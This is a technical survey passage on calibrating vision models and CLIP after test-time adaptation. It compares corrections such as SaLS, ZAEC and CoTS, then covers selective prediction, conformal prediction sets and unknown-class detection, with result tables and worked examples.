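| Correction | CIFAR-10-C, one type | CIFAR-10-C, changing | CIFAR-100-C, one type | CIFAR-100-C, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature from clean images | 22.7 | 12.9 | 9.6 | 51.7 |
| TransCal | 56.7 | 56.4 | 50.0 | 43.6 |
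| PseudoCal | 9.4 | 17.1 | 7.4 | 21.2 |
| Dropout | 16.3 | 15.4 | 13.5 | 11.1 |
| SICL | 6.4 | 5.9 | 7.5 | 6.6 |

PseudoCal does about as well as SICL on CIFAR-100-C when the corruption stays the same, but when the corruption changes, its ECE triples while SICL's hardly changes. TransCal has an ECE of 57 even though 77% of predictions are right. Overconfidence can contribute at most 23 points to ECE at that accuracy, so mean confidence must have been close to 20% and TransCal's temperature far too high. The paper's appendix reports an ECE of 13.9 for TransCal with Tent on CIFAR-10-C, possibly with a smaller network, so these results are weak evidence of how well TransCal works in general.

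The comparison also omits uncorrected outputs, so it doesn't show that any of the corrections beat leaving Tent alone. Some of the paper's other entries look like copying errors. On a small transformer, SICL's ECE is 8.4 with Tent and 8.7 with SAR on both CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. Ten of the twelve figures for the clean-image temperature on ImageNet-C are identical for the two kinds of stream, although the accuracies differ.

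SICL's formula is not fitted to data, so 81% agreement does not necessarily mean 81% accuracy. The factor for content can also penalize easy images. If the model recognizes a truck in all 20 style copies and in 10 of the 20 noisy ones, SICL's confidence is only 0.5, although the model may recognize the truck through the noise because it is easy to see. SICL returns one number per input instead of a distribution over classes, so an operator cannot compute entropy or negative log-likelihood from it.

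The main drawback is that each image needs 40 nearly complete forward passes on top of the ordinary one, though no gradients. Five style copies were enough to bring the average ECE on CIFAR-100-C below 10 points.

### SaLS: restoring the range of the logits

Before adaptation, CLIP is fairly well calibrated on the test data, whereas a network that is adapted to corrupted images usually is not. The unadapted prediction also takes almost no extra compute when the image encoder stays frozen. Several corrections therefore use the unadapted prediction for the same image as a reference and change the adapted logits to match it in some respect.

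Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, match the logit range (largest minus smallest logit). With z for the adapted logits and $z^0$ for the unadapted ones, their sample-adaptive logit scaling (SaLS) computes

$$z' = \frac{\max z^0-\min z^0}{\max z-\min z}\,(z-\min z)+\min z^0.$$

Adding the same constant to all logits doesn't affect the softmax, so SaLS is temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each image:

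$$T = \frac{\max z-\min z}{\max z^0-\min z^0}.$$

Murugesan and colleagues chose the range after finding that the length of the logit vector, which COME holds fixed, is a poor measure of CLIP's confidence. The length fell during adaptation while calibration got worse. This makes sense because CLIP's logits are all large and positive. For example, a cosine similarity of 0.2 becomes a logit of 20 at a temperature of 0.01. The vector's length therefore depends mostly on a component shared by all classes, which has no effect on the probabilities.

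With a ResNet-50 encoder on ImageNet and the ten specialized datasets, SaLS lowered TPT's average ECE from 11.3 to 9.3, removing about a third of the calibration error that TPT had added to unadapted CLIP's 5.0. Shrinking the logit range below its unadapted size raised TPT's ECE on the shifted ImageNet variants, from 16.7 with the unadapted range to 25.2 with half of it and 40.7 with a quarter. TPT's accuracy on these variants is about 44%, so mean confidence at a quarter of the range must have been close to zero.

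### ZAEC: restoring the entropy

Jiang and colleagues found that SaLS matched the logit ranges almost exactly yet left a high ECE. The range depends only on the most and least likely class, while confidence depends mainly on how close the runner-up is. Their own method, zero-shot-anchored entropy calibration (ZAEC), published in August 2026, uses the entropy of the whole distribution. It works on one image at a time:

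1. Compute the entropy of the unadapted prediction, $H_0$, and of the adapted one, $H$.
2. If $H \ge H_0$, leave the adapted prediction as it is.
3. Otherwise, find the temperature T > 1 at which the entropy of the adapted logits divided by T equals $H_0$.

Entropy always rises with temperature, at the rate $\text{Var}_p(z)/T^3$, so there is only one solution. Bisection search finds it by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

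An image with unadapted logits of 2, 1 and 0 has a confidence of 0.665 and an entropy of 0.83. The table shows the confidence each correction would give to several adapted versions of this prediction. The last column is for CoTS, which matches the confidence itself. For simplicity, it assumes that CoTS fits its temperature to this one prediction.

| Adapted logits | Uncorrected | SaLS | ZAEC | CoTS |
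|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.787 | 0.787 | 0.69 | 0.665 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.506 | 0.665 | 0.506 | 0.665 |

In the first row, adaptation doubled the logits, and every correction undoes this with a temperature of 2. In the second, adaptation lowered the runner-up's logit without changing the range of the logits, so SaLS makes no correction, while ZAEC uses a temperature of about 1.33. In the third, the adapted prediction is less certain than the unadapted one. SaLS and CoTS sharpen it, but ZAEC does not, because it never raises confidence.

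The second row also shows that predictions with equal entropy can differ in confidence, and the difference can be larger with more classes. The unadapted prediction in this example has a confidence of 0.665. With 1,000 classes, a prediction that gives one class 0.92 and spreads the rest evenly over the others has the same entropy. In such cases, ZAEC could leave a good deal of overconfidence in place.

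Jiang and colleagues tested the corrections on 15 datasets with the ViT-B/16 encoder. Each cell gives two average ECEs, the first for the four shifted ImageNet variants and the second for the other eleven datasets. Unadapted CLIP has averages of 5.0 and 4.3.

| Adaptation method | Uncorrected | Source-fitted temperature | SaLS | ZAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 12.1 / 9.3 | 6.7 / 6.3 | 10.0 / 7.6 | 5.6 / 4.7 |
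| TPS | 28.5 / 24.3 | 14.1 / 12.8 | 25.1 / 20.2 | 8.2 / 7.4 |
| TDA | 10.9 / 7.5 | 7.1 / 5.9 | 9.3 / 6.1 | 5.6 / 4.4 |
| DPE | 22.4 / 17.2 | 10.8 / 7.2 | 18.1 / 11.6 | 6.7 / 4.5 |
| DLAE | 21.5 / 13.4 | 10.3 / 4.2 | 16.7 / 8.3 | 6.7 / 3.8 |

ZAEC has the lowest average in every row. For every method except TPS, it brings calibration on the specialized datasets close to that of unadapted CLIP. A single temperature fitted on other data beats SaLS on all ten averages, so a separate temperature for each image gives no advantage if the reference quantity is poor.

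An ablation on ImageNet and its variants shows how much the one-sided rule in step 2 matters. Matching the entropy of every prediction, including those that had become less certain, gave TPT an ECE of 5.29, against 5.16 for ZAEC, so the rule adds little. Negative log-likelihood fell only from 1.67 to 1.60. Jiang and colleagues also restored just part of the lost entropy, with the target

$$H_{target} = H+\lambda\,(H_0-H), \qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

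On textures and on ImageNet-V2, ECE fell steadily as λ rose from 0 to 1.

ZAEC transfers the unadapted model's uncertainty even when adaptation has changed the predicted class, but uncertainty about one class may not apply to another. On ImageNet-A, the ECE after ZAEC was 11.1 for DPE, which changed 39% of the predictions, and 8.2 for TPT, which changed 17%. Unadapted CLIP had about the same ECE as TPT with ZAEC. These results weakly suggest that ZAEC leaves more calibration error when adaptation changes more predictions, but they cover only a few methods.

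### CoTS: matching the confidence

*Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) first tested keeping TPT's predicted class for each image but reporting unadapted CLIP's confidence. This gave a lower ECE than SaLS or C-TPT, though SoC, the penalty that pushes less on related classes, did better still. The test shows that most of TPT's calibration error is inflated confidence. But the combined prediction is inconsistent, because the class and its reported confidence come from different distributions.

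Their method, confidence-based temperature scaling (CoTS), removes the inconsistency with a temperature. After the usual TPT update, it does the following for each image:

1. Classify the 63 altered views with the tuned prompt, and keep the six with the lowest entropy.
2. Compute each of these views' confidence under the unadapted prompt as well.
3. Fit one temperature, starting from 1, in 50 gradient steps on the loss below.
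4. Divide the original image's adapted logits by this temperature.

$$T^* = \arg\min_T \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\Bigl(\max_k p_k^{(i)}(T)-\max_k p_k^{0,(i)}\Bigr)^2$$

Here $p^{(i)}(T)$ is the adapted prediction for view i at temperature T, and $p^{0,(i)}$ the unadapted one.

Fitting the temperature to the original image alone gave a higher ECE than swapping the confidences. Liang and colleagues attribute this to too little variation in a single view. But the right temperature can reproduce any confidence between 1/K and 1, so an exact fit to the original image should have given the same ECE as the swap. The 50 steps may have been too few to reach an exact fit.

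The next table compares ZAEC and CoTS on the three adaptation methods that both studies tested. Each cell gives average ECE before and after correction.

| Method | ZAEC, eleven datasets | CoTS, eleven datasets | ZAEC, ImageNet variants | CoTS, ImageNet variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 9.3 → 4.7 | 11.3 → 4.3 | 12.1 → 5.6 | 11.9 → 5.3 |
| TPS | 24.3 → 7.4 | 16.8 → 4.9 | 28.5 → 8.2 | 27.2 → 6.7 |
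| TDA | 7.5 → 4.4 | 6.8 → 5.0 | 10.9 → 5.6 | 8.4 → 4.4 |

CoTS has the lower ECE in five of the six comparisons, as expected if matching entropy sometimes leaves confidence too high. The starting points differ, so these comparisons don't settle which is better.

Applied to TPT, CoTS reaches about the same ECE as the best text-feature penalties and keeps all of TPT's accuracy. On the shifted variants, that accuracy is 60.7%, compared with 58.2% for A-TPT and 58.1% for SoC in the same runs. CoTS is also less sensitive to the starting prompt. Across seven other hand-written prompts, TPT's ECE on the variants ranged from 12.1 to 19.3, and CoTS lowered it to between 5.1 and 6.0. When tuning started from a CoOp prompt, where the penalties had worked poorly, CoTS lowered TPT's ECE on the eleven datasets from 17.5 to 5.6. CoTS adds about 0.05 seconds per image to TPT's 0.2, while SaLS adds no measurable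 time.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, so lower is better. On the shifted variants it was 19.8 for TPT, 17.6 with CoTS and 17.2 for unadapted CLIP. CoTS scores slightly worse than unadapted CLIP even though it is 3.5 points more accurate and has a similar ECE, which suggests that its confidences separate right answers from wrong ones less well.

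### Averaging the views without adapting

Liang and colleagues also tested an ensemble that averages the prediction for the original image with those for the selected views. The weight on the original is the mean cosine similarity between the classes' text features, so the selected views count for more when those features are less similar. On the shifted variants, combining this ensemble with TPT and CoTS raised accuracy from 60.7% to 63.0%, with an ECE of 5.4. About two thirds of the gain came from ImageNet-A.

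They applied the same ensemble to unadapted CLIP, without prompt tuning or a temperature, and the results make it unclear whether the adaptation was worth doing.

| Method | Accuracy, eleven datasets (%) | ECE | Accuracy, ImageNet variants (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 63.95 | 4.33 | 57.22 | 4.98 |
| Unadapted CLIP, ensemble | 65.21 | 4.00 | 61.86 | 5.03 |
| TPT with CoTS | 65.19 | 4.28 | 60.74 | 5.30 |
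| TPT with CoTS, ensemble | 65.22 | 4.31 | 62.95 | 5.38 |

Averaging the views of unadapted CLIP matched TPT's accuracy on the eleven datasets and beat it by 1.1 points on the variants. It was also slightly better calibrated than TPT with CoTS. Prompt tuning added a further 1.1 points on the variants and nothing on the other datasets. The plain average is therefore a better first choice for an operator who already computes 64 views per image, since it needs no backward pass and no later correction.

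### When the unadapted model is the wrong reference

All three corrections assume that the unadapted model's uncertainty is about right. On Caltech101, where unadapted CLIP is underconfident, DPE cut ECE from 5.07 to 1.69 points while raising accuracy from 93.3% to 95.7%. ZAEC then removed the added confidence by restoring the old entropy, which raised ECE to 5.38, slightly worse than before adaptation. CoTS has the same problem with TPT on Caltech101, where ECE fell from 5.9 to 4.4 after TPT and rose to 6.1 after CoTS.

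SaLS did better here, lowering DPE's ECE on Caltech101 to 0.92. It corrects less than ZAEC, which is usually a weakness but helps when most of the added confidence is justified.

ZAEC raised ECE in 12 of the 75 combinations of method and dataset that Jiang and colleagues tested. In 11 of those 12, the uncorrected ECE was below 4 points. The largest increase was 3.7 points, on Caltech101, and the largest reduction was 33 points, for TPS on EuroSAT. ZAEC is therefore a reasonable choice when nothing is known about the data.

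The other kind of error occurs when the unadapted model is overconfident. SigLIP, another vision-language model, had an ECE of 16.0 on EuroSAT before adaptation and 19.9 after TPT. CoTS reduced it to 15.1, which is still far too high, because the unadapted model it used as a reference was already overconfident.

An operator needs a small labelled sample to determine which of these situations applies, because entropy does not distinguish them. If accuracy exceeds the unadapted model's mean confidence, that model's uncertainty is too high to restore in full, and a smaller λ in ZAEC's partial version would keep some of the confidence added by adaptation. The operator can also use the labels to fit a single extra temperature to the corrected outputs.

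### Choosing a correction

| Correction | Labels | Other requirements | Extra computation per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | a recent sample | none | none |
| TransCal | source data | weights comparing source and new data | none once fitted |
| PseudoCal | none | a set of new images | none once fitted |
| Temperature from agreement | source data | several adapted models | none once fitted |
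| SICL | none | access to early layers | about 40 forward passes |
| SaLS, ZAEC | none | the unadapted model | one unadapted prediction |
| CoTS | none | the unadapted model, several views | unadapted predictions and 50 steps on one number |

For CLIP adapted to single images, ZAEC and CoTS are the natural choices, because a temperature fitted to a group of images isn't tailored to any one of them. CoTS suits methods like TPT that already produce many views, while ZAEC needs only the two sets of logits.

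For an ordinary network on a stream, fitting one temperature on a recent labelled sample, and refitting it whenever conditions change, is the most dependable option. Without labels, PseudoCal is reasonable while conditions stay the same, and SICL is worth its computation when they keep changing.

Using the unadapted model as a reference on such streams is riskier. In Han, Yang and Kim's tests on CIFAR-10-C, its ECE was almost twice Tent's, so restoring its uncertainty would probably have worsened calibration. On the sequence of ImageNet-C corruptions with a ViT-B/16, its ECE was less than half Tent's, so a correction like ZAEC might work there, although Jiang and colleagues tested ZAEC only on CLIP.

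## Abstention and decisions based on adapted confidence

The corrections above aim for probabilities that match accuracy, but many systems use confidence only to decide whether to act on a prediction or pass the input to a person. In selective prediction, the model answers when a score for the input, usually its confidence, reaches a threshold, and abstains otherwise. Adaptation can make confidence too high overall, so that predictions above a threshold of 0.90 are right less than 90% of the time. It can also stop confidence from ranking right answers above wrong ones, and then moving the threshold helps little.

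### The risk-coverage curve

Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With $g(x)$ for the score and t for the threshold,

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}[g(x_i)\ge t], \qquad \text{risk}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g(x_i)\ge t]\,\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\ne y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g(x_i)\ge t]}.$$

Lowering t traces the risk-coverage curve. Suppose ten predictions are sorted from most to least confident, and the fifth, eighth and tenth are wrong. The risk is zero at 40% coverage, 25% at 80% and 30% at full coverage. A perfect ordering would put all three mistakes last, so the risk would stay at zero up to 70% coverage and be 12.5% at 80%. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the difference between the actual and perfect orderings' performance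 at a given coverage the selective classification gap. In this example, the gap at 80% coverage is 12.5 points.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all coverage levels, and lower is better. An adapted model can have a lower AURC than the unadapted one just because it makes fewer mistakes, even if it ranks them worse. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) therefore also reports a normalized version,

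$$\text{NAURC}=\frac{\text{AURC}-\text{AURC}^*}{R-\text{AURC}^*},$$

where $\text{AURC}^*$ belongs to the perfect ordering and R is the error rate at full coverage. It is 0 for a perfect ordering and about 1 for a random one. The ten predictions above have an AURC of 0.128 and a NAURC of 0.27. An operator choosing which model to run needs the AURC, and one who wants to know whether adaptation damaged the ranking needs the NAURC.

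### A decision with costs

Suppose a wrong action has a loss of 10, a right one has a loss of 0, and deferring to a person has a loss of 1. Acting on a prediction that is right with probability p has an expected loss of 10(1 − p), which is less than 1 when p is above 0.90. The operator therefore acts when the model's confidence is above 0.90.

After adaptation, the model assigns a confidence of 0.95 to each of 500 inputs but is right on only 80% of them. An operator who relies on that confidence expects 25 mistakes and gets 100.

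| Choice for the 500 inputs | Wrong actions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act on all, as expected from the confidence | 25 | 250 |
| Act on all, as it turns out | 100 | 1,000 |
| Defer all | 0 | 500 |
| Act on the 300 easiest, defer 200 | 15 | 350 |

If a temperature lowers the adapted confidence from 0.95 to 0.80, the operator defers every input, which halves the cost. The last row assumes that the model gets 300 of the 500 inputs right 95% of the time and the other 200 right 57.5% of the time. Acting only on the 300 would cost 350, but this requires a score that separates the two groups, and the adapted confidence is 0.95 for both.

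Rabanser and Papernot call this missing separation ranking error. At a given coverage, it is the accuracy on the best inputs minus the accuracy on the inputs actually accepted. At 60% coverage of the 500 inputs, a perfect ranking selects the 300 easy ones, which gives 95% accuracy. A random choice of 300 gives 80%, so the ranking error is 15 percentage points.

### What a common temperature does to the ranking

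With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\text{gap}/T)}$$

With two classes, a larger gap between the logits means higher confidence at every temperature, so using one temperature for all inputs preserves their ranking by confidence. It can still change which inputs pass a fixed threshold. Doubling all logits squares the odds, which raises a confidence of 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1) to 0.90 (9 to 1). If the threshold is 0.90, a model that sharpens this much will act on every input that used to score above 0.75. Deferring the least confident 20% of inputs instead avoids this problem, though the risk among the accepted inputs can still rise if the images get harder.

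With three or more classes, the order can change because confidence also depends on how many rivals the leading class has.

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, −10 | 0.881 | 0.730 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 0.909 | 0.691 |

The second input ranks higher before the correction and lower after it. Such swaps are incidental, since T is fitted to match probabilities, not to improve the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking, and that only calibrators with access to the network's features improved ranking meaningfully. They also cite earlier studies that disagree about whether calibration helps or harms abstention. In his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), Rabanser concludes that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors.

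Corrections that set a separate temperature for each image can rank inputs in any order. ZAEC gives every sharpened prediction the entropy it had before adaptation, so ranking those images by entropy gives the same order as the unadapted model. This undoes any harm adaptation did to the ranking, but also any improvement.

Extreme sharpening can also make inputs impossible to rank by confidence. In 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class prediction with a logit gap above about 17 rounds to a confidence of exactly 1, so all inputs above that gap get the same score. Logging the logits is safer than logging only the confidence, because the ranking can't be recovered from the rounded scores.

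Some decisions require accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking of predictions by confidence. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) describe a patient with a 30% risk of lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" is probably right, but a doctor needs to know the 30% risk to plan the patient's care. Fisch et al. use artificially perturbed training data to train a separate selector that abstains when the model's confidence is likely to be unreliable. The selector reduced calibration error across coverage levels by 18–25% compared with simpler rules, such as a threshold on confidence. However, they assume a fixed model, and a selector trained for the model's original parameters may not be suitable after Tent updates them.

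### Evidence on ranking after adaptation

Lee, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C for 50 rounds of all 15 corruption types without a reset. They then used AUROC to measure how well two scores separated right predictions from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 50%.

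The adapted model's confidence separated right predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 58.3%, so in about four out of ten pairs of one right and one wrong prediction, the wrong one had higher confidence. The other score, which measured how much adaptation changed the probability of the class the original model had predicted, reached an AUROC of 89.4%.

Lee, Das and colleagues found that gradients from correctly classified images point in similar directions, and that gradients from misclassified images with the same predicted class agree less with these. Because all inputs update the same parameters, they argue, the combined update often fails to raise the confidence of the misclassified images and may lower it.

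Much of the 89.4% may also come simply from comparing a failing model with a better one. After 50 rounds, Tent's error was 45.8%, against 18.3% for the unadapted model. At least 27.6% of all images must therefore have changed from right to wrong, which is 60% of Tent's mistakes. The predicted class changed on those images, so the original class will usually have lost probability. At that point, the operator would do better to go back to the unadapted model than to abstain on the adapted model's doubtful answers. The two AUROCs after one round, when Tent's error was only 12.6%, would be more useful.

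The comparison can also filter images for training. Lee, Das and colleagues include an image in the entropy loss only if adaptation has not lowered the probability of the class the original model predicted.

| Error (%) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.3 | 46.8 | 76.7 |
| New statistics only | 14.5 | 39.3 | 61.9 |
| Tent, 1 round | 12.6 | 36.0 | 68.5 |
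| Tent, 50 rounds | 45.8 | 42.3 | 98.1 |
| Tent with the filter, 50 rounds | 14.1 | 38.6 | 60.9 |

The filter prevents the collapse, but after 50 rounds it beats new statistics alone by a point or less. A fixed confidence threshold worked much worse as a filter. The best of the five values tested, 0.9, let most images through, including many that the model had misclassified. An operator who acts on every prediction above 0.9 would act on the same mistakes.

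Few other studies test ranking after adaptation. COME's false-positive rates support the same conclusion, since Tent ranked its predictions slightly worse than the unadapted model did on corrupted images. Fillioux and colleagues compared accuracy above a series of confidence thresholds for unadapted CLIP, TPT, C-TPT, O-TPT and SoC. This test suits someone who has already fixed a threshold, but it doesn't separate inflated confidence from worse ranking. A model with inflated confidence accepts more inputs at a threshold of 0.9, so it tends to be less accurate on them even if its ranking is as good as before. Comparing models at equal coverage avoids this problem.

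Direct evidence from deployed systems is lacking. These studies use benchmark images with known labels, and none measured how much wrong actions and deferrals harmed people who relied on an adapted model's confidence.

### Warnings without labels

An operator who cannot label inputs quickly needs another sign that the adapted model is failing. Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), in *AETTA*, estimate its accuracy from how often its predictions survive dropout. For each batch:

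1. Classify the images with the adapted model.
2. Classify them ten more times with dropout, and compute the share D of these predictions that differ from the original ones.
3. Average the predicted probabilities over all images and dropout passes, and compute the entropy of this average, $E_{avg}$.
4. Estimate the error rate as

$$\widehat{\text{err}} = \left(\frac{E_{avg}}{\log K}\right)^{-3} D.$$

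Disagreement between dropout passes can be used to estimate error if their predictions are calibrated. Suppose that for some image 80% of passes predict "truck" and 20% "ship", and that these are also the true probabilities. A single pass is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and two passes agree with the same probability.

A collapsed model violates this assumption, so the factor multiplying the disagreement D raises the error estimate when predictions concentrate on a few classes. If the batch-averaged prediction has half the maximum entropy, the factor is 8, and a disagreement of 10% gives an estimated error of 80%.

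The next table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy in each batch for a ResNet-18 that adapted to 15 corruptions in sequence without resets. The alternative estimate is mean confidence after temperature scaling.

| Dataset | Adapted with | Mean confidence | AETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Tent | 41.1 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Tent | 58.3 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet-C | Tent | 19.3 | 5.7 |
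| ImageNet-C | SoTTA | 19.7 | 19.2 |

Most of AETTA's errors with Tent are close to the smallest possible. Each batch has 64 images, so at 50% accuracy even a perfect estimate of long-run accuracy would miss a batch's actual accuracy by about 5 points. AETTA does not work well with every adaptation method. It was hardly better than mean confidence with SoTTA (last row), which learns only from high-confidence images spread evenly over the predicted classes.

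AETTA also assumes that the classes are about equally common, as they are in these benchmarks. Suppose a camera sees only three of ten classes, in equal numbers. Even a perfect model's average prediction over a batch then has an entropy of log 3, or 48% of the maximum, so the factor is 9.2. A disagreement of 5% would give an estimated error of 46%, and the operator would get a false alarm.

Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues used the estimate to decide when to reset failing models. They reset a model when the last five estimates were lower than the five before them, or when an estimate fell below a floor such as 20%. Accuracy rose by 36.8 points for Tent and 48.6 for EATA, which had both been collapsing, but fell by 5.0 to 6.0 points for SAR, RoTTA and SoTTA, which had not. The average gain of 11.7 points over six methods therefore depends on how many of them were failing. The rule makes sense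 when a method is known to collapse.

AETTA estimates accuracy for a whole batch, so an operator can't use it to choose which inputs to defer. The operator can use it to decide when to stop acting on the model's confidence, for example when mean confidence exceeds estimated accuracy by 20 points.

### Falling back on the unadapted model

CLIP's unadapted prediction is available for every image, and for most images adaptation is unnecessary. In *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) sorted TPT's updates by whether the prediction was right before and after. On ImageNet and EuroSAT, more than 90% of updates either didn't change whether the prediction was right or turned a right prediction into a wrong one.

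Their method skips adaptation when the augmented views already agree with the original image. It keeps the views with the lowest entropy, as TPT does, and computes

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i\in S} w_i\,\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i=\hat y_0], \qquad w_i=\frac{\cos(p_i,p_0)}{\sum_{j\in S}\cos(p_j,p_0)},$$

where $p_0$ and $\hat y_0$ are the probabilities and predicted class for the original image. If five of six views agree with the original at a similarity of 0.9 and one disagrees at 0.3, the score is 0.94. Images with high scores keep the unadapted prediction.

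Skipping adaptation on 85% of ImageNet images gave an accuracy of 69.03%, compared with 68.88% when TPT adapted on every image and 66.72% for unadapted CLIP. It also cut the total run time from 7.8 to 2.6 hours. The score separated useful updates from the rest with an average AUROC of 89% on ImageNet and its variants, compared with 61% for a score based on CLIP's own confidence. Counting the agreeing views without the weights worked almost as well.

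Calibration improved much less. Averaged over skip rates, weighted toward low ones, TPT's ECE was 8.60 with this score and 8.77 when the skipped images were chosen at random. Almost any way of choosing which images keep their unadapted prediction would therefore have about the same effect on ECE.

The mixture also creates a problem for abstention that the study did not test. The images that still get adapted are probably the hardest, since the views disagree on them, and TPT raises their confidence. A hard image with an adapted confidence of 0.92 would then rank above an easy one with an unadapted confidence of 0.88. Correcting the adapted predictions with ZAEC or CoTS before applying a common threshold should reduce this problem. The agreement score cannot replace confidence, because some images in the study's examples were misclassified in the same way in every view.

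The unadapted model is often far less accurate than the model adapted on a stream, so returning to it makes sense when the adapted model has collapsed, but not when the adapted model is merely overconfident.

### Prediction sets

Instead of abstaining, a model can return several classes. Conformal prediction chooses them so that the set contains the true class at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The literature calls this rate coverage too, but "inclusion rate" avoids confusion with the share of inputs answered. The basic method has three steps:

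1. Run the model on labelled images that it did not train on, and record the probability it gives to each true class.
2. Choose a cut-off q that about 10% of these probabilities fall below.
3. For a new image, return every class with a probability of at least q.

The 90% coverage holds on average if the new images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones and the model stays the same. Test-time adaptation violates both conditions. Suppose the threshold q is 0.2 and the logits are 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the set contains two classes. Doubling the logits lowers the second probability to 0.117, which leaves only the first class in the set. If the second class is the true one, the set no longer contains it.

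Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, measured the effect with ETA, the filtered version of Tent. They also tested a correction, ECP, that enlarges the sets when the model is uncertain about the new data. It takes the entropy u that 90% of test predictions stay below, and includes class k if

$$p_k\cdot\max(1,u)^2 \ge q.$$

If u is 2, the cut-off is effectively a quarter of its old value. EACP combines this correction with ETA. Each cell gives the inclusion rate (target 0.90), then the average number of classes in the set.

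| Test data | Unadapted | ETA | ECP | EACP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.81 / 2.5 | 0.81 / 2.5 | 0.91 / 7.6 | 0.91 / 8.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.50 / 3.4 | 0.62 / 3.0 | 0.72 / 23.3 | 0.80 / 16.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.03 / 3.4 | 0.05 / 3.6 | 0.27 / 15.1 | 0.30 / 10.1 |
| ImageNet-C, gradually changing severity | 0.59 / 3.1 | 0.69 / 2.9 | 0.84 / 36.6 | 0.88 / 22.4 |

ETA never lowered the inclusion rate and often raised it, because it made the model more accurate, but the rate stayed well below the target. ETA's sets held about three classes whether they contained the true one 81% of the time or 5%, so their size did not indicate when the inclusion rate was low. EACP came closest to the target in every row except the first, where it tied with ECP. Its sets of 16 or 22 classes are too large to act on, but their size correctly signals that an operator should defer.

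These averages may hide a weakness in EACP. Its correction depends on the adapted model's entropy, which adaptation lowers. If the model collapsed and became certain of everything, u would fall below 1 and the correction would vanish when it was needed most. ETA's filter may have prevented that here, but EACP's inclusion rate still fell to 0.70 in the worst window of 128 images on the gradually changing stream. Kasa and colleagues acknowledge that their methods lose the statistical guarantee.

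An operator with 200 recent labelled images can freeze the adapted model and recompute q from its outputs. The inclusion rate would then typically land within about 2 points of 90%, as long as the model stays frozen and the images keep coming from the same distribution. The operator can also use these images to set an abstention threshold, by sorting them by confidence and finding the point where accuracy drops so low that abstaining is better than risking an error.

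## Detecting unknown classes with an adapted model

A threshold chosen on labelled images protects against likely errors among the classes a model knows, but it may fail on inputs from other classes because the labelled images include none. For example, a classifier trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles should adapt to fog and still recognize a truck, but it should reject a house number in fog because none of its classes is correct. The softmax makes rejection hard because it distributes a total probability of 1 among the known classes, whatever the image shows. Updating a model on a stream that contains both known and unknown classes is called open-set test-time adaptation.

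### Rejecting by threshold

The simplest detector rejects an input if the confidence of the model's prediction is below a threshold or its entropy is above a threshold. Dividing the entropy by log K, where K is the number of classes, puts it between 0 and 1.

For detection, AUROC compares known-class inputs with unknown-class inputs, rather than correct predictions with wrong ones. Suppose three known-class inputs have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unknown-class inputs have confidences of 0.7 and 0.5. The known-class input has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

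The false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is the share of unknown-class inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of known-class inputs pass. A detector that guesses randomly has an FPR95 of 95%. AUROC and FPR95 can disagree sharply. If 6% of the known-class images are so blurred that they score below every unknown-class image, and the rest score above every unknown-class image, the AUROC is 94% but the FPR95 is 100%.

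### What entropy minimization does to unknown-class inputs

An entropy step on an unknown-class input raises the logit of whichever known class leads. The step also tends to affect unknown-class inputs more than known ones, because they usually start with lower confidence and the entropy gradient shrinks as confidence approaches 1. In a two-class model, for example, an image of a house number, which belongs to neither class, with confidence 0.82 gets a gradient about five times as large as an image of a truck, a known class, with confidence 0.99. This narrows the confidence gap that the detector relies on.

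In *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-Aware Optimization*, Dong, Chatzi and Fink (2025) measured that difference for models that recognize kitchen actions from video and sound, subtracting the average entropy of known actions from that of unknown ones. A larger difference went with a lower FPR95. Tent reduced the difference. Averaged over six moves from one kitchen to another, it raised FPR95 from 79.1% to 92.8% and lowered AUROC from 65.9% to 51.9%, which is close to guessing. Accuracy on the known actions also fell, from 50.0% to 47.1%, because unknown inputs change parameters that the model also uses for known inputs.

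### The June 2026 study of known and unknown classes

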